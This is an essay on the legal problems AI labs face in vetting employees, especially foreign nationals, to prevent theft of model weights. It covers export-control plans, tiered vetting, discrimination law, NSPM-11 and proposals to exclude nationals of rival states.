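Khawam and Schnabel, in their Just Security article on vetting foreign AI talent, want labs to adopt technology control plans, which are written rules on who may access controlled technology and under what conditions. Defence contractors, chipmakers and universities have used them for decades. BIS looks for six elements in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

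An AI lab would have to change the information-security part. An ordinary company can log who opened a controlled file, but an unreleased model may produce controlled information that was never in a file. Khawam and Schnabel therefore suggest that labs log what employees type into internal models and what the models return. The logs would help a lab detect misuse and determine what it must report to the government if something goes wrong. They would also record employees' work in detail, and perhaps their private questions, so a California lab would have to tell its staff that it was collecting this information.

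Under the article's proposal, there would be three levels of vetting, depending on how much harm a person's access could cause. Each level raises a different legal problem.

| Access | Proposed vetting | Main legal problem for a private lab |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | Export-control status, and a search of government lists of restricted people and organisations | The lab may mistake someone for a person with the same name |
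| Unreleased models, or weapons and cyber evaluations | A review of contacts with certain countries | The review may become a substitute for judging national origin |
| Moving model weights or disabling safeguards | A detailed questionnaire based on the clearance guidelines, with continuing checks | A private employer may not ask some of the government's questions |

Unless an export licence requires a lab to follow a control plan, the plan is only company policy and does not exempt the lab from discrimination law.

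The article's main focus on foreign-person employees is the weakest part of its proposal if the purpose is to prevent theft. A contacts review limited to foreign persons would have skipped Alfozan because he had a green card. A lab should apply each level of vetting to everyone with the corresponding access, including citizens. This costs more and gives the lab sensitive information about more people, but it addresses the actual risk of theft and removes the most obvious evidence of discrimination.

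The SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* also calls for graduated vetting, monitoring and access controls. "SL5" is the highest of five security levels that the research organisation RAND proposed in 2024, and is meant to withstand attacks by the most capable governments. The standard is private and has no legal force, so it cannot by itself justify a citizenship restriction.

### The "substantive contacts" test

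For the middle level, Khawam and Schnabel take their model from section 126.18 of the ITAR. The employer can rely on a security clearance from its own government or look for substantive contacts with countries under US arms restrictions. The test covers:

- regular travel to such a country;
- continuing contact with its agents or nationals;
- business relationships there, or a salary from there;
- other conduct that suggests the person might divert the information.

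The State Department wrote this rule for foreign companies. Under the older approach, a British manufacturer whose engineer was also a citizen of another country had to seek American approval because of that second nationality, which could conflict with British discrimination law. The rule's test let such companies examine the employee's conduct instead. An American lab may borrow the idea, but following the test does not replace an export licence or excuse discrimination.

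The test also needs changing before a lab could use it safely. If the naturalised citizen among the five candidates calls their parents in China every Sunday, they have continuing contact with Chinese nationals. Under the regulation, an employee with substantive contacts in the most heavily restricted countries is presumed to be a diversion risk unless the State Department decides otherwise. A private lab that adopted this presumption would reject many Chinese Americans for keeping in touch with their families, and a court could easily see that as national-origin discrimination.

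The country list is also too narrow. It omits Saudi Arabia, a major buyer of American weapons, so a lab that copied the test exactly would ask about a business partner in Shanghai but not one in Riyadh. A lab would do better to ask everyone about any foreign government or company that pays them, has offered them a job or has sought confidential information from them.

### What labs say they do

Anthropic's statement that it vets staff strictly does not show which questions it asks, whether it asks everyone, or what happens when someone gives a worrying answer. A lab has good reason to keep some of this secret, since a published questionnaire would help a spy prepare. It could still publish the general subjects of its questions, the jobs covered and how to challenge a mistake without revealing much.

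Companies have been more specific about controls that apply to all employees. When Anthropic introduced stricter protections in May 2025, the measures it described included requiring two people to authorise access to model weights and limiting how quickly data could leave the systems that hold them. After Alfozan's arrest, OpenAI said the recorder was sophisticated and designed to evade detection, the Associated Press reported. OpenAI also said it had found no proof that he took source code or customer data.

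### Government help under NSPM-11

NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of 5 June 2026 on AI in national security, could give labs some of the information that they cannot get through their own vetting. Its 120-day deadline for developing partnerships with willing companies was 3 October.

The memorandum lists help with vetting alongside shared threat intelligence, joint testing and better security at data centres, but it does not say what that help would be. Agencies could teach a lab's security staff how foreign services recruit engineers, which would raise few legal problems, but checking applicants' names against government files would raise many.

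The memorandum gives no one a right to this help. Agencies must act within existing law and available funds, and the partnerships' deadline did not require them to vet any employees by October. The Privacy Act of 1974 also forbids agencies to disclose records about citizens and permanent residents without their written consent, unless an exception applies. A lab would probably need employees to sign a consent form before an agency could share anything from their files.

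The Privacy Act does not cover asylees or visa holders, so an agency might find it easier to share information about them. If a lab then received warnings about its foreign staff but none about its citizens, it would have a distorted picture of who was risky. The lab should request the same check for everyone with the same access, or decline to use results that cover only some of them.

### Would a bare recommendation avoid employment law?

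If the government sent labs only a recommendation on access, as Khawam and Schnabel suggest, the duties to disclose background reports would probably not apply. Discrimination law would still apply, because the lab would make the decision.

The lab would be free to ignore the recommendation, so it could not use section 1324b's legal-requirement exception. The recommendation would not by itself satisfy Title VII's national-security exception either.

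Suppose an agency advises the San Francisco lab not to give model weights to the naturalised citizen born in China, and gives no reason. The lab withdraws its offer in response. If the candidate sues for intentional discrimination, the lab can argue that it relied on the advice and not on the candidate's birthplace. This is a reasonable defence because the case would depend on the lab's own motive. It would be much weaker if the lab had sent the agency only Chinese-sounding names, or had noticed that nearly every negative recommendation concerned people of one origin and kept following them.

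A disparate-impact claim would be harder for the lab to answer, because it would have to prove that its practice was job-related and necessary, which would be hard to do for a test it had never seen. The agency might claim that its reasons were state secrets and refuse to reveal them in court. The judge would then have to decide how far the case could continue without them, and either side could lose for lack of evidence it was not allowed to see.

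William Greene, an aeronautical engineer and executive at a defence contractor, lost his job after the government withdrew his security clearance, relying partly on informants he could not question. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Supreme Court held that neither Congress nor the President had authorised such a procedure. In 1960 President Eisenhower issued an order that gives contractors' employees a written statement of reasons and, in most cases, a hearing before a final denial of clearance.

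NSPM-11 contains no similar procedure. A lab employee rejected on a bare recommendation could therefore have less chance to correct a mistake than someone refused access to classified information.

A bare recommendation would avoid some disclosure rules, but it would mostly hide the reasons for a decision that could still be challenged. A better system would give the employee an unclassified summary and let them reply to an official outside the lab. The official could check whether the employee was the person in the file without revealing a source's identity. In the meantime, the lab could suspend the employee's access to the weights but keep them in other work, so that a false alarm would do less damage.

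### Lyons's proposal for federal authority

Lyons wants mandatory counterintelligence assessments and foreign-influence checks at every federal contractor and grant recipient. He also wants Congress to give companies, especially technology companies, federal authority to check their employees for "foreign ownership, control, or influence". The government normally applies that phrase to businesses, for example when it asks whether a foreign shareholder could control a contractor that handles secrets. Congress would have to define what the phrase means for a person, including whether it covers an employee whose mother lives in Tehran.

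Companies are already allowed to investigate employees' foreign ties, so federal authority to do so would matter mainly because it would override state laws such as ICRAA. Khawam and Schnabel prefer narrower preemption that would override only certain state procedures for defined sensitive AI roles, leaving other state protections in place.

Neither version would make it lawful to reject someone for being foreign. A statute that merely allows a check does not require the employer to refuse anyone, so it would not trigger section 1324b's exception. Even a mandatory check would not necessarily trigger it. Congress would have to bar people with particular results, or a particular citizenship, from the job.

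Preemption would do the most harm to people whom a report described wrongly. A narrow statute could reduce that harm by letting a lab withhold sources and methods but requiring it to disclose the basic factual claim. For example, an applicant can respond to a claim that they are a director of a particular drone company without learning who supplied the information.

Another of Lyons's proposals fits discrimination law better. The government would publish a list of organisations it considers part of a foreign espionage effort, such as particular recruitment programmes. Anyone who knowingly took money or another material benefit from a listed organisation would commit a crime, whatever their nationality. A lab could ask all its staff about the same list. The proposal would have covered Lieber's salary if the government had listed the university that paid it.

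Lyons argues that companies need such a law as a "hook" to dismiss people who join these programmes. He overstates the difficulty, because a private employer can dismiss someone for hiding a second job without proof of a crime, if it enforces the rule evenly. The list would still help a small lab that lacked the expertise to tell an intelligence front from a genuine research institute. But if officials listed an organisation on weak evidence, a researcher might have to choose between a legitimate grant and a career in the United States.

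He also proposes protection for people who report that a foreign government is pressuring them. He testified that Chinese nationals are often the first victims of this system, through threats to relatives and bans on leaving China. A lab can adopt part of this idea without new legislation by promising that an engineer who reports a threat will not lose their job merely for having received it. Without that promise, an employee whose family has been threatened has a strong reason not to report it.

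### Excluding nationals of rival states

Some senators want to keep Chinese citizens out of the Energy Department's national laboratories. The government controls access to those sites, and Congress could impose the restriction by statute. The contractors that run most of the laboratories would then be legally required to follow it. Private AI labs have no equivalent requirement, so extending the policy to them would take a statute or another valid federal rule.

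A serious argument for exclusion is that vetting relies on information labs cannot verify. According to Lyons, a Chinese citizen who refuses to help state intelligence can face imprisonment under the 2017 National Intelligence Law. An American company cannot check what happened in a police interview in Chengdu, and a trained agent will lie on a questionnaire about foreign contacts. A nationality rule is cheap to apply, does not depend on honest answers, and would have kept Ding out of Google.

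Excluding foreign staff could do serious harm, because American labs depend heavily on foreign talent. Just Security notes that Beijing recruits researchers through programmes including Qiming, and has also approached leading figures with no ties to China. An excluded engineer might take a job in China and bring years of experience gained in America. Lyons, who wants much tougher action against Chinese espionage, still calls America's ability to attract talent, including Chinese talent, one of its most decisive advantages.

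Nobody has measured how many researchers a ban would drive away. The number would probably be much smaller if the ban covered only the few employees who can move model weights than if it covered everyone at AI labs. Even a narrow ban might discourage students who expected to want those jobs later. The risk of losing talent is therefore a good reason to avoid a broad ban, but a weaker argument against restricting the most dangerous access.

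The argument about coercion is a stronger objection to a narrow ban. A naturalised American may have parents in Shanghai whom Chinese officials can threaten, and an American with no foreign relatives can have debts or a grievance. If a foreign intelligence service knew that a lab refused to hire its country's citizens, it would have more reason to approach people the ban didn't cover. The ban might still make the service's work harder, but the lab could not relax its checks on everyone else.

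Labs can also reduce the danger without deciding whom to trust. Alfozan allegedly entered a room he had no authority to use, and Ding moved confidential files to a personal account for almost a year. Locked rooms, limits on uploads and a second person's approval for copying weights would apply to citizens and foreigners alike. These measures cannot stop a researcher from remembering an idea, and they can slow legitimate work, but a nationality rule will not fix a lab's security if one engineer can copy its most valuable model unnoticed.

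### The five candidates under a tiered plan

The San Francisco lab's engineering opening belongs at the highest level of Khawam and Schnabel's plan because the engineer will be able to copy model weights. The lab should ask all five candidates the same questions about outside employers, foreign payments, attempts to recruit them and past handling of confidential information. It should also apply the same technical limits to whichever candidate it hires.

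Suppose the Saudi candidate discloses that a government-backed fund in Riyadh has offered them a job next year. The lab may ask what the candidate has agreed to, whether the fund expects them to bring anything, and when they plan to leave. It may reject the candidate if the arrangement creates a real conflict of interest, provided it would reject the Canadian over the same arrangement with a fund in Toronto. It may not treat every Saudi as a risk because of the charges against Alfozan.

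Even if the Chinese citizen has no outside commitments and answers every question convincingly, the lab still has to judge how much it can verify. It could offer the job but allow access to the weights only when a second engineer is present, and apply the same rule to every new employee during the first year. The candidate born in China who is now an American and an engineer from Ohio would both start on the same terms.
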